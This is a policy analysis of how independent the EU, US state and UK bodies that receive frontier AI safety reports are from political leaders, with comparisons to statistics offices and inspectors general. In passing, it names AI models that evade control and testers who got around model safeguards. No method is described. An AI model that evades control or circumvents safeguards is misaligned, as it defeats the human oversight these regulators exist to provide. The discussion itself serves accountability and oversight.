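EU staff rules protect individual officials. The Commission can't fire a permanent official for an unwelcome finding, because dismissal requires a disciplinary case or proof of incompetence. But it can move officials to other posts, and it can retire senior ones early "in the interests of the service". An official who considers an order irregular can demand that a superior confirm it in writing, and must then obey unless the order is manifestly illegal or would breach safety standards. The written confirmation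 leaves evidence for an auditor, a court or a parliamentary committee.

### Who can put pressure on the Commission

Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union requires commissioners to be "completely independent" and to take no instructions from any government. They serve for five years, and a national government can't recall its country's commissioner, even if a previous government nominated her. Outside the normal political process, only the Court of Justice can remove a commissioner, for serious misconduct or because she no longer meets the conditions of the job.

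The Commission's president can remove a commissioner almost at will. A commissioner must resign if the president asks, and the treaty lists no grounds for such a request. The president can also give the AI portfolio to someone else.

Governments also have influence at the end of a term, because they nominate the next Commission. Thierry Breton, who signed the 2024 decision as commissioner, resigned in September 2024. He wrote in his resignation letter that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked France to withdraw his nomination for a second term. His case shows that a commissioner who wants to stay needs the goodwill of both their government and the president, though nothing indicates that the AI Office played any part in it.

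The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission if a censure motion wins two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of all members. It has never done so, although Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in 1999 when it expected to lose such a vote. Dismissing every commissioner is too drastic a response to a dispute over one AI report. Members can more easily put written questions to commissioners, and in answer to one member, Virkkunen revealed how few of the Office's staff work on safety.

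| Test | EU AI Office |
|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the head? | The Commission can transfer or retire the head; no government can |
| Who can give instructions? | The department's director-general and the commissioner |
| Who decides on publication? | The Commission for what it receives; developers for their own summaries |
| Who can start enforcement? | The Commission, without another body's lawyers |
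| Who can abolish or bypass it? | The Commission can reorganise the Office; only the Parliament and the Council can take the task away from the Commission |

A commissioner who wanted to keep a report from the public would usually have a lawful reason. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk but not the reports about them, and it requires officials to protect trade secrets. Under the Code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Anyone in the EU can request a Commission document and challenge a refusal in court, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

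### Pressure from Washington

The best-documented pressure on the Commission comes from the United States. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code anyway in July, about two months late.

Most of the later threats concern the EU's laws on online platforms. In July 2026, US lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The Commission fined Google €890 million the same month. Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Such an investigation could give the White House grounds for new tariffs.

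The threats seem to have had some effect. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* summarises a Financial Times report from September that the threats had influenced the Commission's handling of cases against US companies for 18 months and had divided officials over how firmly to enforce the rules. One unnamed official told the newspaper that the Commission avoids needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure keeps it from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true, since the Commission can open a case and then time its announcements for a quiet week, impose a smaller fine or prolong talks with the company.

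Retaliation can also target individuals. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Breton and four campaigners from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Breton had left office by then, and the complaint was about platforms rather than AI. But the treaties can't protect a commissioner from a foreign government's visa policy, and Virkkunen and her staff would know about his case.

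Some evidence also suggests that the EU can withstand American pressure. iPress' *Трамп знову посилює торговельні погрози. Цього разу Європа не ведеться* relays Politico's argument that the EU has become less vulnerable to Trump's threats, partly because the US Supreme Court struck down his largest tariffs. The AI Office sent its first requests to American developers a month after the threats over Google. Sending requests carries little political risk, however, and the Commission has not yet had to decide whether to take a leading American model off the market during a trade dispute.

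The European Commission handles both trade negotiations and AI regulation. In early July, officials from its trade department and its technology department, which presumably houses the AI Office, travelled to Washington for what a spokesperson called a "dialogue about a dialogue", according to Lrytas' *„Politico“: Europa mokosi iš savo klaidų* (2026). The Trump administration wanted the talks to include the EU's competition rules for platforms, while Brussels tried to keep them technical. Nothing suggests that anyone offered leniency under the AI Act, and in a dispute over environmental rules a Commission spokesperson said that the EU's regulatory autonomy was not up for negotiation (Dnews' *Οι ΗΠΑ απειλούν την ΕΕ για τους «πράσινους» κανόνες της*). But no rule separates the people who could offer leniency from the people who read reports to the AI Office.

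The Commission also wants European AI companies to succeed. Its 2024 decision tasks the Office with both investigating developers and supporting AI that contributes to the EU's "competitiveness and the economic growth". Von der Leyen told national leaders in November 2026 that the EU was raising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the head of Mistral took part in the same discussion. If a Mistral model proved dangerous, the Commission would have to act against a company it wants to succeed. It might find it easier to announce a bad result for an American developer, at least when no trade deal depended on it.

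### The stronger rule for data protection

EU law demands much more independence of the bodies that supervise the use of personal data. In the German states, the bodies that supervised private companies' use of data were subject to state oversight, so a state government could influence or replace their decisions. Germany argued that this oversight only made sure that the supervisors followed the law. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice ruled that the oversight breached the EU's data-protection directive, which required supervisors to act with "complete independence".

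The Court held that the Commission had to show only a risk of political influence, not actual interference by a government, because supervisors might comply in advance with what they expected the government to want. It also said that a government might favour a supervised company because it is the company's partner or customer, wants to use the company's databases for taxation or policing, or wishes to protect the economy. All of these reasons could apply to a government that buys frontier AI.

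Germany also made the democratic argument that appears in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that officials must answer to a government that answers to parliament. The Court replied that democracy did not require a minister to control the supervisors, because parliament could still appoint them, set their powers by law and require them to report on their work, and courts could review their decisions.

*Commission v Hungary* (2014) dealt with early dismissal. The Hungarian parliament had elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner for six years in 2008. Hungary then replaced his office with a new authority, cut his term short at the end of 2011 and appointed someone else. The government called this a reorganisation. The Court accepted that a country may reorganise its supervisory authority, but held that it must let the current supervisor finish the term unless the existing legal grounds for ending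 it are met. Otherwise every supervisor would work under the threat of being removed through a reform. The judgment came in April 2014, less than six months before Jóri's full term would have ended, so it helped later supervisors more than it helped him.

The AI Office would probably fail this standard, since a commissioner can direct its work and the Commission can reorganise it at any time. But both judgments interpret the words "complete independence" in data-protection law, and the AI Act contains no such requirement for the Office. The Office's defenders can also argue that the Commission, unlike a German state ministry, is independent of governments under the treaties. That addresses the worry about national leaders, but not the Court's point about a superior with an economic interest in the result.

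The EU uses the stronger model to oversee its own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor serves a five-year term, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss the supervisor early. The supervisor also oversees how EU institutions comply with the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The official responsible for checking whether the Commission uses AI lawfully is therefore much harder to remove than anyone in the AI Office.

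### Why the EU has no separate AI agency

In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament called for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, though mostly with coordinating tasks. According to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which relays a Euractiv report, negotiators scaled this down to an office inside the Commission, where the extent of its autonomy remained a sensitive question.

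A separate agency with the power to fine developers would face a legal difficulty because of a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two other bodies run a scheme for scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged payments under the scheme. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not wide discretion, because that would transfer political choices to a body that the treaty had not authorised to make them.

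The *Meroni* doctrine makes a strong agency harder to design but doesn't forbid one. In 2014 the Court let the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, restrict short selling (bets that a share will fall) in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions. The agency can also fine credit rating firms under a law that lists the infringements and the range of fines for each. AI is less suited to such lists. Deciding whether a developer has reduced a risk *enough*, or whether to recall a model that millions of people use, requires the kind of broad judgement that *Meroni* reserves for the institutions.

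Lawmakers could give an agency with a protected head the job of receiving the reports, testing models and publishing its findings, and leave decisions on fines and recalls to the commissioners. *Meroni* would be a much smaller obstacle to this division, since testing and publishing involve less discretion over policy. The commissioners could still refuse to act, but the public would already have seen the findings.

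The proposals of late 2026 are more modest. Finland and Estonia want the EU to have an "independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models, and Hungary has asked for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. It is unclear from the summary whom the capacity should be independent of. The November open letter called for the existing powers to be used fully and for the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. None of these plans, as reported, would take enforcement away from the Commission. Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the Office needs more powers or resources, so the Commission will be the first to judge its own office.

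### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act created a scientific panel of outside experts who can formally raise issues with the Commission. The panel now has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. They must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk although nobody has classified it that way. The alert must give reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf.

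After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to examine the model, but it has no duty to do so, and the Act doesn't require it to publish the alert. If it does act, it must first inform the AI Board, where representatives of the 27 member states sit, but people outside the Commission may not learn of a warning it ignores.

The Commission also chooses the panel's members, for renewable terms, which gives it some influence over a body that might criticise it. But 60 scientists with careers elsewhere would be harder to silence than one official. If the Commission ignored them, members could resign in protest, although confidentiality rules would limit what they could reveal. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss the summer's incidents, and Punto Informatico reports that the Office followed its advice when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The advice seems to have been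 ordinary rather than a formal alert, and no alert has become public.

### When the report is about a government

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This is broader than California's definition or the American practices on control incidents. If a developer learned that a police force had used its frontier model to profile people unlawfully, it might have to tell the Office.

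How often that would happen depends partly on which risks developers assess. While the Code was being drafted, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that risks to fundamental rights and democracy belong at the core of developers' assessments. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that they don't.

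The Act has a larger gap for the armed forces and intelligence services. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. A general-purpose model on the commercial market stays within the Act even if a defence ministry also uses it, so the developer still has to send the Office its Model Report. The report would cover the model's abilities and general risks, but the ministry's own system would fall outside the Act.

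The national security exclusion follows from the treaties, which leave national security to each member state, and governments would probably not have accepted the Act without it. It also means that the Office's independence from national leaders does little to expose the conduct they would most want to hide. For example, an engineer could use the Office's confidential whistleblower tool to report that an intelligence service was using a model against the opposition. If the system served only national security, the Office could not use the Act to investigate, and the complaint would have to go to a court or oversight body in that service's own country.

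## How far are US state offices and the UK institute protected from political leaders?

In California, New York and Illinois, developers send most frontier AI reports to an official whom the governor appoints, and none of these states' AI laws protects that official from dismissal. But the attorney general, whom voters elect separately and the governor cannot dismiss, brings the lawsuits. This independence helps only if the attorney general finds out what developers have reported. The UK AI Security Institute has less legal protection than any of the state offices, yet it has kept publishing, while CAISI has mostly stopped publishing about new American models.

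The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns federal officers, so it didn't stop the three states from protecting their own.

### Who receives the reports

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Incident notices | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | AI office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
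| Summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | AI office | Emergency agency |
| Yearly summary by the recipient | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws also require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. That authority may be a police force, so the first official to hear of an emergency may not work for the governor.

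The director of California's Office of Emergency Services serves at the governor's pleasure, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 8585.1* (2026), although the state Senate must confirm the appointment. Governor Gavin Newsom chose the current director, Caroline Thomas Jacobs, in March 2026. She seems to have been chosen for her professional experience, since the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces appointments 3.3.2026* (2026) says she had worked at the Office of Emergency Services for five years and run the state's energy safety regulator for another five. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the new governor can replace her immediately.

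California's legislature could have given the director a fixed term but did not. When an appointee has no fixed term, state law lets whoever made the appointment end it. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 1975 to John Mayfield, whom Governor Ronald Reagan had appointed to a regional coastal commission. The law that created the commission set no term, so Reagan's successor could dismiss him.

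In New York, the head of the AI office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor can dismiss at will under the New York State Senate's *Section 202* (2014). The department's first superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, was Governor Andrew Cuomo's chief of staff when Cuomo nominated him, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011).

The superintendent can also merge or abolish units and decide what each one does, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 205*. The RAISE Act requires the department to have an office for frontier AI, so a superintendent could not lawfully drop the task. But the superintendent could give it to a small team that also has other work.

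Illinois uses its emergency management agency, whose director the governor appoints. The state constitution lets the governor remove appointed officers for incompetence, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Illinois courts have generally let the governor judge whether one of those grounds exists. They made an exception in 1976 for the state elections board, because its members need independence from the governor. A new AI commission might qualify for the same exception, but an ordinary agency director probably wouldn't.

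New York and Illinois both charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. This makes it harder for a governor to cite a lack of money as a reason for leaving the office without staff, though the governor still influences how many people it hires.

### Who sees the yearly summaries

None of the three laws requires the recipient to publish individual incident reports, and all three exempt these reports from public-records requests. The yearly summary is the only account of incidents that the recipient must produce, and it must present them anonymously and in aggregate.

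New York's summary is the hardest to suppress because the governor's opponents receive it directly. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the office to send it to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the senior member from each party on two technology committees. California and Illinois require only that the summary go to the legislature and the governor.

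New York and Illinois also ask the recipient to recommend changes to the law and to include any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The official decides what is relevant, so an outspoken one could warn legislators about a problem that the incident figures don't show, while a cautious one could include almost nothing.

New York's office can go further by making rules. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, for example on what developers learn after an incident. The office does not have to use this power, so a superintendent who wanted to know less could choose not to make any rules.

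### What the attorney general finds out

An attorney general who can't be dismissed still has to know that something has happened. The three states differ a good deal on this.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, incident notices go to the attorney general and the emergency agency at the same time. Both must review them, and either can pass them to the legislature. If the governor told the agency to ignore a notice, the attorney general would already have a copy. From 2028, the attorney general will also receive the redacted version of each developer's yearly audit. But the summaries of risks from internal use go only to the agency, so a governor's appointee could be the only official to read about a dangerous model before it causes an incident.

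The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the state's Office of Emergency Services pass an incident report to another state agency but doesn't require it to tell the attorney general. If the office decided that an incident fell below the threshold, the attorney general might never see the report.

The attorney general can also get information from a developer's employees. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. From 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature a yearly summary of these reports. Information about a developer can therefore reach the attorney general without going through the governor's office. But an employee must be willing to come forward, and may not know what the company has already told the state.

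New York's office must "consider" sending reports to the attorney general "as appropriate", so it can decide not to send them.

New York first chose a stronger arrangement. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul originally signed, reproduced by Counsel Stack, required developers to disclose incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the new office replaced the attorney general as the recipient of incident reports to bring the law closer to California's. The attorney general also lost the right to read developers' unredacted safety plans, and the maximum penalties fell. They had been $10 million for a first offence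 and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

The change moved the reports from an elected official to a subordinate of the governor. Nothing suggests that Hochul wanted to hide reports from the attorney general, and companies have a fair interest in similar rules across states. But the change shows that a legislature can weaken this check without reducing the attorney general's independence.

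### What a separate election protects against

The best example of an attorney general checking a governor's own department concerns COVID-19 rather than AI. In January 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published a report on deaths from the disease in nursing homes. Governor Andrew Cuomo's health department had left residents who died after transfer to hospital out of its count. James's staff asked 62 homes for their own figures and concluded that the department might have undercounted deaths by as much as 50%. The department released a higher total the same day.

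James could do this because she didn't need the governor's permission to publish and because her staff could get the figures from the homes. Without the homes' figures, she would have had only the numbers Cuomo's officials chose to release. New York's attorney general will be closer to that position under the RAISE Act, unless the AI office shares its reports or a developer's employee provides the information.

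James and Cuomo were both Democrats, so sharing a party doesn't always protect a governor, though it probably discourages some investigations. The governors and attorneys general of all three states were Democrats when the AI laws passed, and they had good reasons to avoid a public quarrel with each other. They have fewer reasons to avoid one with a Republican president. When he signed SB 315 in July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker criticised Congress and the president for not passing similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

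A governor can also influence who holds the office. Newsom appointed Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as California's attorney general in 2021 to fill a vacancy. Voters elected Bonta the following year. Newsom couldn't dismiss him after that, but Bonta owed his start in the job to Newsom.

Political ambition can make an attorney general more or less willing to act. Eliot Spitzer and Cuomo both went from attorney general of New York to governor, and James briefly ran for governor in late 2021, after her office's investigation into sexual harassment had led Cuomo to resign. An attorney general who hopes to become governor has a motive to expose a governor's failures, but that motive also makes it easy for the accused to call the case political, as Cuomo's side did with James. The same attorney general may go easy on a developer whose executives could pay for a future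 campaign.

Illinois puts the penalties into a fund connected with the attorney general's office. This financial motive may encourage enforcement, but a developer could complain that the office benefits from suing it.

If the attorney general decides not to sue, nobody else can sue instead. California and Illinois reserve the penalties for the attorney general, and neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under its AI law. The offices that receive reports in New York and Illinois can impose their own fines of $1,000 a day, but only when a developer fails to file or correct a basic disclosure statement, which covers matters such as its ownership and contact details. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) doesn't extend this power to incidents.

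The penalties in these laws also apply only to developers. An attorney general who learned that a governor had ignored an alarming report could publicise the failure or look for another legal basis to act, but couldn't use the AI law against the governor. In many cases the attorney general would also represent the state agency involved.

### Gaps in what developers must report

California's definition of catastrophic risk exempts lawful federal activity. New York's law has the same exemption, and the Illinois Senate passed a bill with the same wording. None of the three has a similar exemption for state governments, so in principle a developer might have to report a catastrophic risk from a model that a governor's own agencies use.

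The rest of the definition makes this unlikely. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. If officials deliberately used a model to watch journalists, they would be overseeing it, and the surveillance would probably not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The developer would then have nothing to report to the state, even if the office receiving reports were independent.

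Federal leaders can't dismiss state officials, but they have other ways to weaken state AI laws. IAPP describes a White House executive order that aims to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A federal reporting standard could also replace a state's own if the state accepts it as equivalent. New York would still require developers to send its office a copy of each incident report they file with the federal government, but California and Illinois would not. All three states would treat a breach of the federal standard as a breach of state law, but without those copies, the attorneys general of California and Illinois might struggle to prove one.

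### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its purpose with an announcement. In February 2025, four months before the Trump administration gave CAISI its current name, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

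The UK institute's staff have some protection as civil servants. British law requires departments to recruit civil servants on merit, and the Civil Service Code requires them to be honest and objective. A minister can't normally pick or dismiss an analyst. But the code also requires civil servants to serve the government of the day. It would give much more support to an analyst who refused to falsify a result than to one who published a result against the minister's wishes.

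The institute nevertheless publishes findings that developers would probably prefer to keep quiet, including its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI and the vulnerabilities it found in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.

Each of these examples has limits. Kimi K3's developer is a Chinese company with little obvious influence in London. OpenAI and Anthropic published the vulnerabilities themselves and could choose the wording, and the *Trends Report* did not rank developers by name. Developers also give the institute access voluntarily, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. Still, the examples show that a body can criticise the industry without formal independence from ministers.

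Law explains little of why the UK institute can publish more freely than CAISI. Neither body has a protected director or a duty to publish. The White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. British ministers are not known to have given the institute a similar order, but a future government could do so without a new law.

Findings that were unwelcome to ministers are much harder to name. The closest example is the institute's work on vulnerable safeguards. The government has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, and evidence that attackers can get around such models' safeguards is awkward for the ministers who promoted the deals. But the institute was assessing products, and it is not known to have published an assessment of how a British minister, police force or intelligence agency used one. This may reflect its remit more than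 timidity, since ministers set it up to examine models, not the government. Either way, we can infer little from its publication record about whether it could publish a finding against the government.

Anyone can also request the institute's documents from the department under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and an independent regulator can order their release. The department can refuse requests for reasons such as national security or commercial interests. A cabinet minister can override the regulator's order, though the courts can review that decision.

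The table applies the five tests to the four recipients and to the attorneys general.

| Test | California Office of Emergency Services | New York's AI office | Illinois emergency agency | The three attorneys general | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the head? | The governor, at will | The superintendent, whom the governor can dismiss at will | The governor, who generally judges whether there is cause | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment | Senior officials, under civil service rules |
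| Who can give instructions? | The governor | The superintendent and the governor | The governor | Nobody, on whether to sue under the AI laws | The Secretary of State |
| Who decides on publication? | The office, but it must send a yearly summary to the legislature | The office, but it must send a yearly summary to leaders of both parties | The agency, but it must send a yearly summary to the legislature | The attorney general, within confidentiality rules | The institute in practice, subject to ministers |
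| Who can start enforcement? | The attorney general | The attorney general; the office for missing disclosure statements | The attorney general; the agency for missing disclosure statements | The attorney general | Nobody, because testing is voluntary |
| Who can abolish or bypass it? | The legislature; the office can accept a federal standard instead | The legislature; the superintendent can reorganise the office | The legislature; the agency can accept a federal standard instead | The legislature can redirect reports or remove powers | Ministers, without legislation |

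### The proposal for a single British regulator

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator. The UK currently divides the work among existing regulators, such as those for communications, data protection and finance. The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, so its reply would be due in November, but it is unclear whether it has responded.

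A regulator with its own statute could demand the information that the AI Security Institute has to request. If Parliament gave it authority over public bodies as well as companies, it could also examine how departments use AI, which is where human rights law applies most directly.

The UK institute's ability to resist ministers would depend on how Parliament protected its head. Dismissing the head of the data protection regulator requires a vote of both Houses. The law also gives ministers only limited grounds for removing the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies. But in January 2025, when ministers wanted the authority to do more for economic growth, its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure without anyone having to prove that he had done anything wrong. Ministers chose Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business,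 as his interim replacement.

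## Does protection from dismissal change what public bodies report?

Protection from dismissal probably makes officials more willing to report unwelcome findings, but nobody has measured the effect well, and some bodies with strong legal protection have given in to governments anyway. The recipients of frontier AI reports are too new to provide enough evidence. CAISI is three years old and has published only a few model evaluations. Older bodies whose findings can embarrass a government, such as statistics offices, the watchdogs inside US departments, and central banks, provide more evidence.

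Few studies examine what these bodies published. Most use something easier to count, such as how long the head kept the job, which is better evidence of officials' job security than of how candidly they report.

### Argentina's inflation figures

In January 2007 the Argentine government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. Annual inflation had passed 12% the year before, and price controls and subsidies had failed to bring it down. The official rate stayed below 9.7% throughout 2007, while people surveyed expected as much as 30%.

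In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) checked the official figures against prices that the government didn't collect. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, his software copied prices from the websites of large supermarkets, each selling about 20,000 products, in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. He averaged the price changes within each category of goods, such as milk, then combined the categories into an index, using the official index's weights in every country except Venezuela. If both indexes were accurate, they should have risen at about the same rate.

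In four of the countries, the online and official inflation rates were similar. Chile's prices rose by 3.00% a year online and 3.19% in the official index, and Venezuela's rose by 27.43% online and 29.38% in the official index. But in Argentina the online rate averaged 20.14% and the official rate 8.38%. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while its official index rose by 35%.

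Cavallo looked for innocent explanations, but none could account for the gap. Prices also rose much faster than the official rate at a second Argentine supermarket with wealthier customers, and among the 597 products that came under price controls at some point. INDEC published the exact contents of the basic food basket it used to measure extreme poverty, so he could price the same basket himself. By March 2011, its cost had risen by 91% at online prices and 31% in the official figures.

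The official rate rose and fell with the online rate but at a much lower level, and an index built from one third of the online rate closely matches the official one. Cavallo therefore suspects that somebody changed the total at the end of the calculation, when only a handful of people see it, rather than the thousands of individual prices. He says that how the rate was manipulated remains an open question.

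His main Argentine index covers one retailer in one city, whose goods make up about half of the official index by weight. The index also starts nine months after the takeover, so it can't show that the official figures were sound before then. A comparison of Argentina's consumer price index with its GDP deflator, a broader official measure of prices, partly fills this gap. The two rose together from 1994 to 2006 and diverged after 2007.

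This is strong evidence that the government published false figures after it removed the staff, but weaker evidence that a rule against dismissal would have prevented this, because the government did more than remove staff. It also took over the whole institute, and in 2011 it threatened private economists with large fines and jail if they kept publishing their own estimates. Leaders willing to go that far might have ignored a rule protecting the staff too.

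The case does show that a government needs to control only a few people to change a published result. INDEC's price collectors could have kept working honestly without affecting the published figure. The same could happen with an AI test, where many engineers run the model but one or two senior officials approve the summary.

### The US jobs report

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000. Hours later Trump announced he had fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom Biden had nominated. He called the figures "rigged" but offered no evidence, according to Camino Gonzalez (2025), in *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*.

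McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term. Commissioners normally serve the full term, but the president can dismiss them, according to PBS's *Trump seeks to fire Bureau of Labor Statistics director*. Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, a longtime bureau official, became acting head, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025). Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, as her permanent successor but withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

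The first report after the dismissal showed an even weaker job market. The bureau estimated that employers added 22,000 jobs in August and that unemployment rose to 4.3%, according to Mediaite's *Just 22,000 Jobs in August* (2025). Nobody appears to have shown that political pressure has changed the bureau's figures since then.

The way the bureau works may explain this. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, career economists run the bureau's surveys without direction from the Labor Department. A commissioner who wanted different numbers would therefore need their help or have to overrule them. The bureau also announces its publication dates in advance, so people would notice a missing report. Most frontier AI reports have no set publication dates. When CAISI publishes nothing about a new American model, outsiders can't tell whether it has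 an unwelcome result, a late one or none.

The dismissal is still a clear example of what officials fear. Most removals leave some doubt about the motive, but here the president acted within hours of a publication and cited its contents. McEntarfer published the figures without any legal protection, and her successor did the same after seeing her dismissed. It is harder to know how the risk of dismissal affects choices that attract less attention than the monthly total, such as whether to start a survey whose results might annoy the White House.

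### Dismissing the inspectors general

Inspectors general are officials inside federal departments who audit programmes and investigate staff misconduct. They are the closest American parallel to a body that might examine how a government uses AI, because they inspect the government.

On 24 January 2025, in his first week back in office, Trump dismissed most of the Senate-confirmed inspectors general. Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, puts the number of agencies affected at 18, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts 15 out of 25. Among the Cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept their inspectors general.

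The law has never required the president to have cause to dismiss an inspector general, but he must tell Congress 30 days in advance. After Trump removed several in his first term, Congress also required the president to give "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted by Law & Crime). The inspectors general dismissed in 2025 got a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and Congress got no notice.

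Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Even if she had, the rule would only have delayed their dismissal, because Trump could have sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that she postponed the remaining claims, including back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026 she set out the next steps towards a ruling on those claims, and there is no sign of a final judgment yet.

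The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compared the number of reports from Cabinet departments' inspectors general between October 2025 and March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. The offices issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports on average. The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer audits, although two departments' offices issued more than before.

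The dismissals are only one possible cause of the decline. The offices had lost 19% of their staff since December 2024, and the three with the deepest cuts, at the Treasury, Education and Housing, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, all of more than 50%. A government shutdown also took up 43 days, almost a quarter of the six months. The Partnership discusses the shutdown as a reason for late publication but not for the lower counts. The analysis gives every report equal weight, whether it reviews one clinic or a national programme.

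Comparing the departments that lost their inspector general with the two that didn't would not reliably separate these causes. Two offices are too few, and Homeland Security had two further funding lapses of its own. The officials who kept their posts had also seen what happened to their colleagues, so they weren't free of the threat.

### What changed inside the reports

NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* comes closer to examining what reports contain. It draws on interviews with 11 current and former employees of inspectors general's offices, most of them unnamed. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, previously advised the secretary she now oversees. She ended her office's public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they were distracting senior staff. NOTUS also saw drafts of a report from which she had removed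 whole sections on the loss of primary care doctors.

Mason replied that the sections were outside the report's scope and that she alone makes the final decisions. An inspector general may have good reasons to cut a draft, and the staff who object may be wrong. But because the drafts are written records, this case is some of the best evidence that a change of leadership altered what a watchdog told the public.

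This evidence is more about replacement than fear. A government that dismisses an official can put an ally in the post, and the dismissal also shows everyone else the risk. Protection from dismissal addresses both, but only until the term ends and the government can choose a successor. NOTUS also has evidence of fear, including an employee at the Education Department's watchdog who said that "nobody wants to speak up about anything" and a former inspector general who described self-censorship in many offices.

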